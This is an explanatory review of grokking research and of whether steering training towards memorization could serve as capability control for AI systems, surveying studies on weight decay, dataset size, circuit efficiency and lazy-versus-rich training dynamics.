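# Can Deliberately Blocking Generalization Limit Dangerous AI Capabilities?

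## What blocking generalization would mean

Blocking generalization is a possible way to limit what an AI system can do. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network gives the right answers on a set of examples. The network may do this by memorizing each example or by learning a rule that also covers other cases. Developers would block generalization by steering training towards memorization, at least for some abilities, in the hope that a system without the rule cannot do the dangerous things the rule makes possible.

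Modular addition is a simple example of the difference. It works like clock arithmetic: to add two numbers modulo 113, add them as usual and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on 30% of them, about 3,800, and held back the rest. A network could get all the training sums right either by memorizing a table of answers or by learning to add. Both networks would give the same answers on the training sums, but the one relying on a table would have no entries for the held-out sums and could only guess, with a 1 in 113 chance of being right.

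A network generalizes when it performs correctly on cases that were not in its training data. It memorizes when it fits the training examples individually, without a rule that covers new cases. A network is in a memorizing regime while its training accuracy is near perfect but its accuracy on held-out cases is poor.

The networks of Nanda and colleagues went through both. They had memorized the training sums by about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training examples), but their accuracy on held-out sums stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it climbed to nearly 100%. The researchers then analyzed a trained network and found the rule it used. The network represents the number *a* by the sine and cosine of an angle *wa*, where *w* is 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*. It represents *b* the same way and combines the two using the trigonometric identities for the sine and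 cosine of a sum. It then scores every candidate answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is correct. A single value of *k* would give some wrong answers nearly the same score as the right one, so the network adds up the scores from five values, which all peak together only at the right answer. Deleting those five components from the network's output reduced performance to chance, while deleting all the other components slightly improved it. A mechanism like this one, which turns inputs into outputs inside a network, is called a circuit.

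### Grokking, and what its absence means

Grokking is generalization that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers on incomplete tables of mathematical operations and tested whether the networks could fill in the blanks. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4. In their best-known run, they trained on half the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely moved before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up.

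That delay shrank as the training set covered more of the table, until training and validation accuracy rose more or less together. On one operation, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the network memorized its training examples but never generalized within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table.

There is no settled threshold for how long a delay must be to count as grokking. The delay was about a thousandfold in the division run and roughly sevenfold in the addition runs of Nanda and colleagues. It was less than threefold in *ExPLAIND* (2025), another study of addition modulo 113, where training accuracy was near perfect at about step 800 and held-out accuracy reached 100% at step 1,939. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) says that the definition "is not strict", and that people tend to find a run more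 grokking-like when the gap is longer and the jump more abrupt.

Much of this research relies on weight decay, a training penalty that keeps shrinking the network's weights. With the settings of Nanda and colleagues, each step shrinks every weight by a thousandth, so a weight that the examples did nothing to sustain would halve in about 700 steps. Weight decay is the most common form of regularization, which is any pressure added to training that favours some solutions over others. In these experiments it usually favours the rule over the table, because the rule can give the same answers with smaller weights. A recent review, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), treats training time and the strength of regularization as control parameters for when generalization appears.

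In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) varied weight decay on a toy task, which was to decide whether a string of thirty 1s and 0s has an odd number of 1s among its first three digits. With too little weight decay, the network only memorized its training examples. With more, it memorized first and generalized later. With still more, it generalized without memorizing first, and with too much it learned nothing. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) had already named these four outcomes in *Towards Understanding Grokking*.

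| Outcome | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | rises | rises at about the same time | Addition modulo 113 with at least 60% of the sums (Nanda and colleagues) |
| Grokking | rises | rises much later | The same task with 30–50% of the sums |
| Memorization | rises | stays low | The same task with 10% or 20% of the sums, over 40,000 epochs |
| Confusion | stays low | stays low | The 1s-and-0s task with too much weight decay (Pearce and colleagues) |

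In three of the four rows, the network "does not grok", so the phrase can mislead. It can describe a network that never generalizes or one that generalizes without a delay. Only the first is useful to a developer who wants to limit capabilities, because the second gains the full ability sooner than a network that groks.

Both senses are in current use, sometimes within a single paper. Nanda and colleagues write that grokking does not occur for addition modulo 401, where the network learned the rule immediately, and also that it does not occur when they remove weight decay, where the network never learned the rule. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, counts a run as having grokked if its held-out accuracy ever reaches 70%, with or without a delay, so a run that failed to grok failed to generalize. Jeffares and van der Schaar instead use "no grokking" to mean standard generalization.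 Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that tuning can eliminate grokking in a simple linear model. The tuning eliminates the delay before generalization, so the theorem does not show how to block generalization.

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) reports an unambiguous case of blocked generalization. The researchers trained the usual network on half the sums in addition modulo 97 and changed only how they divided the table, always putting *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* in the same half. A random division splits about half of these mirror pairs between training and held-out data. Keeping every pair together gives the training half less distinct information, though it is the same size, and held-out accuracy stayed low across ten repetitions. The researchers call this anti-grokking. The strategy would need to produce this outcome,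 which occurred here in a setting where the developer controls every example.

A network that has not generalized by the end of training might still do so if trained for longer. At step 50,000, the division run of Power and colleagues appeared only to have memorized its training data, but it generalized later. That run used no weight decay, whereas the addition networks of Nanda and colleagues did not generalize without some form of regularization. Differences in training length or in the optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights) may explain this. Whatever the reason, leaving out weight decay does not by itself guarantee that a network will keep memorizing.

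A model can still be capable if its training stops before a grokking transition. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) compares transformers before and after grokking and finds that they reason along the same paths. Models whose training stopped as soon as they had fitted their data performed as well as the grokked ones, given enough training examples that combine several facts.

These results may also be hard to apply to large systems. Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that grokking is not a practical concern in training frontier models, because held-out performance normally follows training performance closely in large-scale training, and attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed by mid-2025. Pearce and colleagues thought the largest models might grok many separate things at different speeds, which an overall curve could hide. If Jeffares and van der Schaar are right,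 the developer of a large model would have to create a long memorizing regime rather than prolong an existing one.

### Capability control

The idea that an AI system might be safe because it is weak predates these experiments. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided methods for controlling an advanced AI into motivation selection, which shapes the system's goals, and capability control, which limits what it can do. One form of capability control he describes is stunting the system with slow hardware, less memory, or a restricted supply of data, according to Danaher's summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

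Bostrom doubted that stunting an AI's abilities would work, because a system stunted too much is just ordinary dumb software, while one stunted too little can overcome its handicap. He was no more certain about restricting its data. Even if the system sees only facts about peptide chemistry, those facts may carry clues about many other subjects, and a sufficiently intelligent system might work out a good deal by reasoning alone.

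Blocking generalization has the same aim as stunting, but stunting limits what goes into the system, while blocking generalization tries to change what the network learns from it. This bears directly on the peptide worry, because inferring unseen facts from narrow data is generalization. A network that had only memorized its peptide chemistry would infer nothing from it, but it would also be useless to a chemist who asked about a new peptide, so the dilemma about degree still applies in full. One solution might be to limit only some abilities. Participants in the discussion under *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group post on the same chapter, debated whether having many capabilities at different levels makes an AI easier or harder to stunt.

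Recent work takes the selective approach. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define capability control as interventions that establish and enforce limits on what a model may do, so that nobody can elicit a blocked capability through ordinary use or deliberate attack. They distinguish it from alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. Alignment depends on context, and attackers exploit this by presenting a harmful request as, say, a teaching exercise. Capability control would prevent a model from giving detailed guidance on making a pathogen more lethal in any context. The interventions can act on the training data, on the learning process, or on the deployed system through filters and monitors. Blocking generalization would have to act on the data or the learning process.

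Siddiqui and colleagues also distinguish suppression, which keeps an ability in the weights but unused, from removal, after which the ability is absent and the model would have to learn it again. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly suppresses abilities. Data filtering, which leaves chosen material out of the training data, and unlearning, which tries to erase what a model has already learned, are both meant to achieve removal. However, several studies have found traces of supposedly unlearned knowledge that later came back. Nobody yet has a test that can certify that an ability is absent rather than just hidden.

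A network that appears only to have memorized its training data may already have learned part of the rule. In experiments on addition, Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit for addition formed between about epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while the network's errors on held-out sums showed no improvement. In the run without weight decay, they found no sign that the circuit formed at all. Two networks can therefore do equally badly on the same held-out test when one has learned most of the rule and the other has not started to learn it.

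### What a developer might block

"Generalization" covers a lot, and a developer could set out to block quite different things under that name.

The broadest target is all general competence, and blocking it would leave a system that stays close to its training examples on every subject. Such a system would generalize even less than narrow AI, the older kind of system that engineers built for a single task. A chess program is narrow, but it generalizes within chess because it must play well in positions that are new to it.

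A more modest target is competence in one subject, such as virology, in a model that generalizes normally everywhere else. Data filtering is the obvious tool, but Siddiqui and colleagues list its weaknesses: the developer has to find nearly all the relevant material; much of that material also has good uses, such as vaccine research; and a model that can still reason generally may reconstruct the missing knowledge from harmless facts. The last weakness connects this target to the broader one, because it comes from the general competence that filtering leaves intact.

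A developer might also want to stop a learned behaviour from spreading into settings where it does not belong. For example, a model trained to refuse harmful requests may start refusing harmless ones as well. Developers cannot block all generalization in this case, because they want the model to refuse harmful requests that were not in its training. They aim to control where the behaviour appears, which may not change the model's abilities.

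Success with one of these targets is weak evidence about the others. For example, if a model knows no virology because its training data contained none, that is little reason to think anyone could build a useful model that doesn't generalize at all.

The proposal to limit AI by blocking generalization rests mostly on research done for other purposes. Power and colleagues wanted to understand how networks generalize. Liu and colleagues looked for ways to "de-delay" generalization, and Tian and colleagues built their anti-grokking split to test explanations of grokking. Work on data filtering and refusal is closer to this proposal, but it targets particular hazards and tries to preserve the model's general competence. Nobody appears to have published a test of the whole strategy on a frontier model. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect, and results that researchers consider training failures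 may be the most relevant here.

Three tests give a common measure for such different material:

1. Does the intervention block generalization? The figure to look at is held-out accuracy, set beside training accuracy and followed for long enough, whatever the researchers call the outcome.
2. What useful performance is lost? A block that takes away everything people want from the system is no better than not building it.
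3. Does the block survive further training? Where a developer has withheld a subject, a relearning test can measure this: researchers train the model further on that subject and record how much data or computing brings the ability back.

The network that learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the sums shows that a model can pass one test and do badly on the others. At epoch 1,400 it passes the first, because it gets every training sum right and has poor accuracy on the rest. It does badly on the second because it can do little more than repeat 3,800 sums that its makers already had. It fails the third without anyone attacking it. Nanda and colleagues kept training it on the same data with the same settings, and some 9,000 epochs later it could add.

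## Theory: why networks move from memorizing to generalizing

The addition network of Nanda and colleagues learned the general rule for adding long after it had every training sum right, so something other than errors on the training data was still changing its weights. A developer who wants to block generalization needs to know what that was. If it is a pressure that developers can remove or reverse, a network might keep memorizing permanently. If every kind of training produces that pressure, the network will eventually learn the rule anyway.

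### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces. A network gives every possible answer a score, known as a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss then has two parts:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × ½*P*²

Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer, averaged over all training examples, so it is higher when the network gives correct answers less probability. *P* is the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), and λ is the strength of weight decay.

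Cross-entropy stays above zero even when every answer is right. An example whose correct answer has probability 0.9 still contributes 0.105, and raising the probability to 0.99 cuts this to 0.010. Varma and colleagues prove that once a network gets every training example right, multiplying all its logits by any number above 1 lowers the cross-entropy. A network can usually do this by enlarging its weights, but that increases the weight-decay penalty. Training settles where slightly larger weights would reduce the cross-entropy by as much as they would increase the penalty.

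A network with perfect training accuracy can therefore still reduce its loss by finding a cheaper way to produce the same logits. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm. They explain grokking with three ingredients:

1. The network can fit its training data with a memorizing circuit or with a generalizing one.
2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient.
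3. The network learns the generalizing circuit more slowly.

The difference in speed explains why memorizing comes first, and the difference in efficiency explains why it doesn't last.

The researchers built a simulation with almost nothing else in it to check that these ingredients are enough. Two fixed lookup tables represent the circuits. The generalizing table has the right answer to every training and test example, while the memorizing table has the right answers to the training examples and confident wrong answers to the test examples. Training adjusts only a multiplier on each table, and the network's output is the sum of the two scaled tables.

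Each multiplier is the product of two numbers that training adjusts separately. One of them starts at zero, and it grows at a rate that depends on the other, so a small starting value for the other makes a table slow to learn. The researchers also assign each table a weight norm, which sets its efficiency. They ran the simulation three ways:

| Run | Norm of generalizing table | Norm of memorizing table | Starting value, generalizing | Starting value, memorizing | Test loss |
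|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1 | 2 | 0.005 | 1 | High, then falls late |
| Generalizing table less efficient | 4 | 2 | 0.005 | 1 | Never falls |
| Equal learning speeds | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Falls along with training loss |

With all three ingredients, the generalizing table began to grow noticeably at about step 2,500 and then took over from the memorizing table. Raising the generalizing table's norm from 1 to 4 prevented this. The correct answers to the test examples were still available to the network throughout training, but it did not learn to use them.

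That run is the outcome a developer would want, except that a stable memorizing network could still contain a weak copy of the generalizing rule. Varma and colleagues prove a theorem about which combination of circuits minimizes the loss when several fit the training data equally well. Depending on how fast a circuit's output grows with its weights, the best solution either drops the less efficient circuit completely or keeps it at lower strength. With the simulation's settings, each table's multiplier is inversely proportional to the cube of its norm. If the generalizing table has a norm of 4 and the memorizing table a norm of 2, the best solution would keep the generalizing table at an eighth of the memorizing table's strength. That is too weak to change the answers, but the rule would be suppressed rather than removed.

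The simulation shows that the three ingredients are sufficient for grokking, but because the researchers chose the norms by hand, it can't establish that real networks have them.

### The critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues argue that in a real network, the amount of training data determines which circuit is more efficient. Suppose a network has learned *D* examples and the developer adds one more. If its circuit already gives the right answer to the new example, the same weights produce the same logits. If not, the network must store something extra, which increases its weight norm. A rule covers new examples automatically, so its weight norm stays the same as *D* grows, while a memorizing circuit's norm increases with nearly every example.

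A memorizing circuit should be more efficient than a generalizing one for a handful of examples and less efficient for a very large number. The critical dataset size is the number of examples at which the two are equally efficient.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that memorizing costs 1 unit of squared weight norm per example, and that a rule producing equally large logits costs 1,000 units in total:

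| Training examples | Cost of memorizing | Cost of the rule | Cheaper circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 1,000 | Memorizing |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Equal |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | Rule |

The critical size is 1,000 examples. The real cost of memorizing need not rise in a straight line, as long as it rises.

Weight decay multiplies the penalties for memorizing and for learning the rule by the same factor. With 200 examples and λ = 0.1, the penalties are 10 for memorizing and 50 for the rule. With λ = 1, they are 100 and 500. Memorizing has the smaller penalty either way, so Varma and colleagues predict that the critical size does not depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as there is some. Stronger decay may make the network switch sooner, but it shouldn't change which circuit it ends up with. Their experiments on ungrokking, in which a network that has generalized goes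 back to memorizing when it trains on a smaller dataset, are consistent with this prediction.

The researchers also used addition modulo 113 to measure separately how large a norm memorization and the rule each need to produce the same logits. To get networks that only memorized, they trained on random answers, which follow no rule. To get networks that relied on the rule, they trained on large parts of the addition table and checked that more than 95% of the output came from the trigonometric method. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logits, but the rule networks did not. The norm needed varied a lot between random starting points, and a few memorizing networks were more efficient than the rule networks, but the overall pattern still fits the derivation well.

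A small task may have too few possible examples to reach its critical size. This might explain why Power and colleagues' network never generalized on *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, even when trained on 95% of the table. But the result would look the same if the rule took longer to learn than the training run lasted.

The theory has some gaps. Varma and colleagues call the critical size "an oversimplified concept", because a network's random starting weights and the course of its training affect which circuits it finds. They also don't explain why networks learn the generalizing circuit more slowly. The biggest gap is that the theory depends on weight decay, but networks sometimes grok without it, as in the division run of Power and colleagues. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce the loss, may itself favour efficient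 circuits. If so, switching off weight decay would weaken the pressure towards the generalizing circuit without removing it.

### How the rule forms before accuracy jumps

Nanda and colleagues could track a rule as it developed because they knew its final form. The network uses five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Each corresponds to a circle, because the sine and cosine of an angle give a point on a circle, and the network adds numbers by combining rotations on that circle.

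A wrong answer can score almost as well as the right one on one circle but much worse on another. On the circle with *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 lands almost exactly on the right one and scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. On the circle with *k* = 35, the same wrong answer lands nearly opposite the right one and scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, the wrong answer totals about 1.4 and the right answer totals 5.

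Most of the network carried out this method. Of the 512 neurons in its middle layer, 433 followed a simple formula involving only one of the five circles. Replacing their activity with that formula raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

The researchers then went back through training with two measures. Restricted loss keeps only the five circles in the network's output, and so tests how well the rule works alone. Excluded loss removes those five components and tests the network on its training sums, to see how well it does without the rule. The two measures divide training into three phases:

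- **Memorization, up to epoch 1,400.** Excluded loss fell along with training loss, so the network was not using the rule to get its training sums right.
- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** Excluded loss rose while training loss stayed low. The network was coming to rely on the rule for sums that it had already memorized. The sum of the squared weights fell steadily.
- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** The squared weights fell sharply, and the loss on held-out sums finally dropped.

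The jump in held-out accuracy therefore came after the network had built the rule, when weight decay removed the memorized answers that were interfering with it. The efficiency theory would predict the falling weights. Varma and colleagues saw the same order of events in a run of their own. The rule was contributing more than memorization to the correct answers by step 1,500, but test loss did not start to fall until step 3,500. They caution that their measure tends to overstate the rule's share.

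A developer could not easily use these measures as a warning. Both require knowing which five circles the finished network will use, and Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when a jump would come.

### Memorization time and generalization time

The efficiency theory mainly explains which solution training ends with. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, study how quickly a network could reach each solution. They trained small transformers of many sizes on half the table for division modulo a prime *p*, for up to 5,000 epochs, with ten random seeds for each combination of model size and prime.

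They define two times, both in epochs:

- **Generalization time** (*T*gen) is how long a network takes to reach 99% accuracy on the held-out half of the division table.
- **Memorization time** (*T*mem) is how long a network of the same size takes to reach 99% training accuracy on random data with the same information content. Random data contains no rule, so the network can only memorize it.

Memorization time turned out to depend on how full the network was. Song and Ye estimated that their transformers could store about 0.785 bits per weight. The share of capacity that a dataset fills, *f*, is the number of bits needed to store its answers divided by the number of bits the network can hold. Across different primes and model sizes, the measurements fell close to one curve:

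*T*mem ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.11*f*)

For *p* = 113, half the division table has 6,328 examples, which take about 43,300 bits to store. These would fill a tenth of the capacity of a network with about 550,000 weights, and the formula gives a memorization time of about 37 epochs. In a network with 110,000 weights, they would fill half the capacity, and memorizing them would take about 3,100 epochs, or about 85 times as long.

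Generalization time also falls as networks get larger, but less steeply. This produces three regimes. The smallest networks learn neither the training examples nor the rule within the training budget. Somewhat larger networks learn the rule before they could have memorized the data, so they generalize without a delay, even though many of them have room to memorize the whole training set. Still larger networks memorize first and grok later.

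If this explanation is right, consistent grokking should begin at the model size where the two times are equal. Song and Ye compared this predicted size with the smallest model that generalized late in all ten runs. Across ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, though the predictions were typically about 48% too large. The error varied with the training settings, so anyone using the method would have to recalibrate it for each setting. The close match also results partly from measuring generalization time and the delay in the same training runs.

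The two times also explain why grokking becomes less consistent as the dataset grows. A larger prime means a much larger table, which takes longer to memorize, while generalization takes slightly fewer epochs. In a separate fit from the curve above, with different constants, Song and Ye fitted formulas for both times to primes from 97 to 139 and extended them to larger primes. On this extrapolation, the range of model sizes in which memorizing is faster narrows as *p* increases and disappears at about *p* = 168 (95% interval 149 to 193). Beyond that point, the formulas predict that no model size will consistently show delayed generalization.

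The prediction was roughly right. Song and Ye found five exceptions, at *p* = 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. However, networks past the limit are more likely to skip memorizing than to get stuck in it. Of the 190 runs at *p* = 199, 157 generalized with no delay, 30 generalized late, and 3 were unresolved.

### From lazy training to feature learning

Another explanation concerns a network's features, the intermediate quantities it computes from its input. These features start out random because the network's initial weights are random. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the features barely change, and the network fits its data by combining them differently. In feature learning, also called rich training, the features adapt to the task.

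Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that what looks like memorizing is lazy training. If *w*₀ stands for the starting weights, a lazy network's output is approximately

*f*(*w*) ≈ *f*(*w*₀) + ∇*f*(*w*₀) · (*w* − *w*₀)

where ∇*f*(*w*₀) lists how much the output changes when each weight changes slightly. Because this list stays fixed, training a lazy network is like fitting a straight-line formula with a very large number of terms. It can match the training examples and still fail on new ones if the random features don't suit the task.

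The researchers illustrated this with a simple task in which the answer depends on the input's position along one hidden direction. If the input has *N* dimensions, a lazy network needs on the order of *N*² examples to learn the task, while a network that learns features needs on the order of *N*. For 100 dimensions, ignoring constant factors, the lazy network needs 10,000 examples and the other needs 100. Kumar and colleagues observed that with an intermediate number of examples, a lazy network fits its training data but does badly on test data until its features line up with the hidden direction.

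In one experiment, a network trained with plain gradient descent and no weight decay grokked while its weight norm rose. The same thing happened in a small network trained on addition modulo 23. These results are a serious problem for any theory in which a falling norm causes all grokking. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal role of the weight norm as unclear. The efficiency theory remains a good account of networks trained with weight decay, but its evidence covers only those networks.

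Kumar and colleagues could also control the delay directly by multiplying the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, and the network stays lazy for longer. With a small constant, it learns features from the start. Lowering the constant eliminated the delay in Nanda and colleagues' addition transformer.

Another experiment kept the inputs fixed and varied how well the answers suited the network's starting features. The network generalized immediately when the match was very good and grokked when it was moderately poor. When the match was very poor, the network never generalized with the amount of data it had.

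#### What ends the lazy period

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved how long the lazy period lasts in a broad class of networks that start with large weights and have a little weight decay. Suppose the starting weights are α times their usual size. Weight decay shrinks them over time *t* by a factor of e^(−λ*t*), so the extra scale has gone when α × e^(−λ*t*) is about 1. Solving for *t* gives

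*t* ≈ (ln α) / λ

The network stays lazy until about this time and then changes abruptly. Halving the weight decay doubles the wait. Doubling it through the starting weights instead requires squaring α, for example from 100 to 10,000. In the researchers' experiments on addition, a network without weight decay still eventually generalized perfectly, but more gradually.

After the lazy period, training moves towards a solution with a small weight norm, which may not generalize. Lyu and colleagues constructed a classification task in which the lazy solution generalizes and the small-norm solution does not. The network reached perfect training and test accuracy, but its test accuracy dropped sharply as training continued, an effect they call "misgrokking".

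Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, explain what drives feature learning after a network has fitted its data. Weight decay keeps the network's outputs slightly short of their targets, so some error always remains. For a two-layer network with fixed features, the fraction of any part of the target that remains as error is

2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

where Λ measures how strongly the current features can express that part. To take invented numbers, if 2λ is 1, a part with Λ = 9 keeps 10% of its error and a part with Λ = 1 keeps 50%. The largest fractions remain where the features are weakest. In modular addition, reducing this leftover error strengthens the features that the rule needs.

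The theory predicts a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate (the size of each training step) and λ is the weight decay. Pracher and colleagues tested this on a grid of 7,560 small networks learning addition modulo 23, and the timing matched the prediction. A smaller grid of transformers showed the same pattern. On other modular tasks, *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) measured a weaker dependence, with exponents of 0.50 for the learning rate and 0.64 for weight decay, where the theory predicts 1 for both. Even a perfect match would not prove that feature learning causes the delay, because some linear models with fixed features have the same timing.

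### When memorizing would last

The theories agree that many of the settings that prolong memorizing do not make it permanent. They differ more on what would.

| Account | Memorizing is a stable end state if... | Memorizing is only a delay if... |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit efficiency (Varma and colleagues) | the dataset is below the critical size, or something else makes the rule less efficient than memorizing | the dataset is above the critical size and the rule is slow to learn |
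| Two timescales (Song and Ye) | the account does not cover this case | the network can memorize the data faster than it can learn the rule |
| Lazy training without weight decay (Kumar and colleagues) | the network never leaves lazy training, or has too little data to learn useful features | features change slowly and there is enough data |
| Lazy training with weight decay (Lyu and colleagues; Pracher and colleagues) | the small-norm solution does not generalize, or decay is too strong for the rule's features to grow | decay is weak but not zero |

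Song and Ye's account has no stable memorizing state because it compares two finishing times. Their averages exclude runs that do not finish within the training budget, so a network that memorized forever would have no generalization time to compare.

The clearest disagreement is about strong weight decay. According to Varma and colleagues, the strength of weight decay does not affect which circuit the network ends up with. Pracher and colleagues derive a limit on weight decay above which the features needed for the rule can never become strong enough. The two results may be compatible, since Varma and colleagues compare circuits that already work, while Pracher and colleagues ask whether the rule can develop at all. They also use different loss functions. Using strong weight decay to block generalization would be risky in practice, because even stronger decay stops the network from fitting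 its training data. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) presents a model in which the delay before generalization can occur without weight decay, but regularization determines whether the network can reach a given level of test performance.

Limiting the data has the broadest theoretical support, since both the efficiency theory and the lazy-training account of Kumar and colleagues predict that a network with too few examples will not learn the rule. It is also the least convenient option for a developer who wants a useful model, because such models normally learn from a lot of data. The alternative in the efficiency theory is to make rules less efficient than memorized answers. Varma and colleagues did this in their simulation by changing one number, but a developer would need a form of regularization that has the same effect in a real network.

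Keeping a network lazy would only partly block generalization. A lazy network can still generalize on any task that suits its starting features, as happened in Kumar and colleagues' experiment when the answers matched those features well. It would lose only the abilities that depend on learning new features, and there is no reason to expect those to be the dangerous ones.

All of this theory describes networks that learn one task. Varma and colleagues expect a realistic model to contain many circuits, with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds. They think the transition in modular addition is sharp because no circuits fall between an efficient rule that is learned slowly and an inefficient table that is learned quickly. If each rule in a large model has something like its own critical dataset size, the training data would far exceed that size for common skills such as grammar,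 but might fall below it for a subject that appears in only a few documents. It would then be easier to keep a model from generalizing in one rare subject than to keep it from generalizing at all.

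## Small networks: regularization, data quantity and training order

Experiments on small networks can test these theories one setting at a time. A developer would want to know whether a setting changes the solution that training ends with, or only how long the network takes to reach it. A run that stops too early can't distinguish between these, but the trend across runs can help. If the network takes steadily longer to reach the solution as a setting changes, and failures first appear roughly where the time needed would exceed the length of the run, a delay is enough to explain the failures.

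### How the wait depends on each setting

In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Anish Kataria trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer of neurons feeds the next. They learned either addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. Kataria combined the two tasks with three network widths and four values each of training data, learning rate and weight decay, which makes 384 configurations. Each ran once, for up to 150,000 steps. Training broke down in 28 of them. Of the 356 completed runs, 297 reached 95% accuracy on held-out examples. Kataria fitted a formula to the time those 297 took:

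*T*grok ∝ *H*^(−0.27) × *D*^(−2.04) × *η*^(−0.50) × *λ*^(−0.64)

- ***T*grok** is the number of training steps before held-out accuracy passes 95%.
- ***H*** is the width of the network (128, 256 or 512 neurons per layer).
- ***D*** is the share of all possible examples that the network trains on (30%, 50%, 70% or 97%).
- ***η*** is the learning rate.
- ***λ*** is the strength of weight decay (0.1, 0.3, 1 or 3).

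The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the formula gives ratios between waiting times, not absolute numbers of steps. All the exponents are negative, so lowering any of the four settings lengthens the wait.

A developer who wants to prolong memorizing can halve the share of examples, which multiplies the wait for generalization by 2^2.04, or about 4.1. Cutting weight decay tenfold multiplies it by 10^0.64, or about 4.4. Doing both multiplies it by about 18, if the two effects are independent. A network that would have generalized at step 5,000 then takes 90,000 steps. One that would have generalized at step 10,000 takes 180,000, and would count as a failure in Kataria's experiment. The real factor is probably larger than 18, because Kataria also found that weight decay matters more when data is scarce. Halving the width multiplies the wait by only 1.2.

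The formula is a rough guide, accounting for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the waiting time. Kataria also tested a version with interaction terms by leaving out all the runs at one value of a setting and predicting them from the other runs. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and one in ten was off by a factor of about 2.5 or more.

### Weak weight decay

Kataria makes the stronger claim that when weight decay is below about 1.0, generalization is "structurally suppressed regardless of training duration". If this is right, developers could prevent generalization by keeping weight decay below that threshold, which is easy to do.

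The data do not support this. Half of the 384 configurations used a weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3, both below the proposed threshold. At most 28 of those 192 runs broke down, so at least 164 finished. Only 59 runs in the whole sweep finished without generalizing. Even if all 59 were among these 164, the other 105, or 64%, generalized. The share was under 60% at the weakest setting, but when Kataria repeated one of those weakest configurations with five random starting points, all five networks generalized, at about step 13,000. In another configuration, chance decided whether a network generalized before the cut-off at step 150,000. Because training stopped at a cut-off, the sweep can't show that any network would fail to generalize regardless of training duration.

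A second sweep shows the trend more clearly. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained networks on 20% of the sums in addition modulo 97, for up to 400,000 steps. These are their results for an MLP with four layers:

| Weight decay | Runs that generalized | Average delay after fitting the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | none generalized in time |
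| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 steps |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 steps |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,000 steps |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,000 steps |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | never fitted the training data |

Between 0.0005 and 0.0001, weight decay falls by a factor of 5 and the delay rises by a factor of 4.9. This is close to the inverse relation that Pracher and colleagues derived from their theory of feature learning. If it continued, the delay would be 440,000 steps at 0.00005, slightly longer than the run, and one network out of three did just make it. At 0.00001 it would be 2.2 million steps, more than five times the length of the run. The networks that "never" generalized are therefore the ones that a simple delay would have kept waiting. The transformers in the same study fit this pattern too. All three generalized at a weight decay of 0.1, after about 203,000 steps on average, and none did at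 0.01, where the same relation would give about 2 million. (The transformers used a different optimizer, so their weight-decay values are not comparable with those in the table.)

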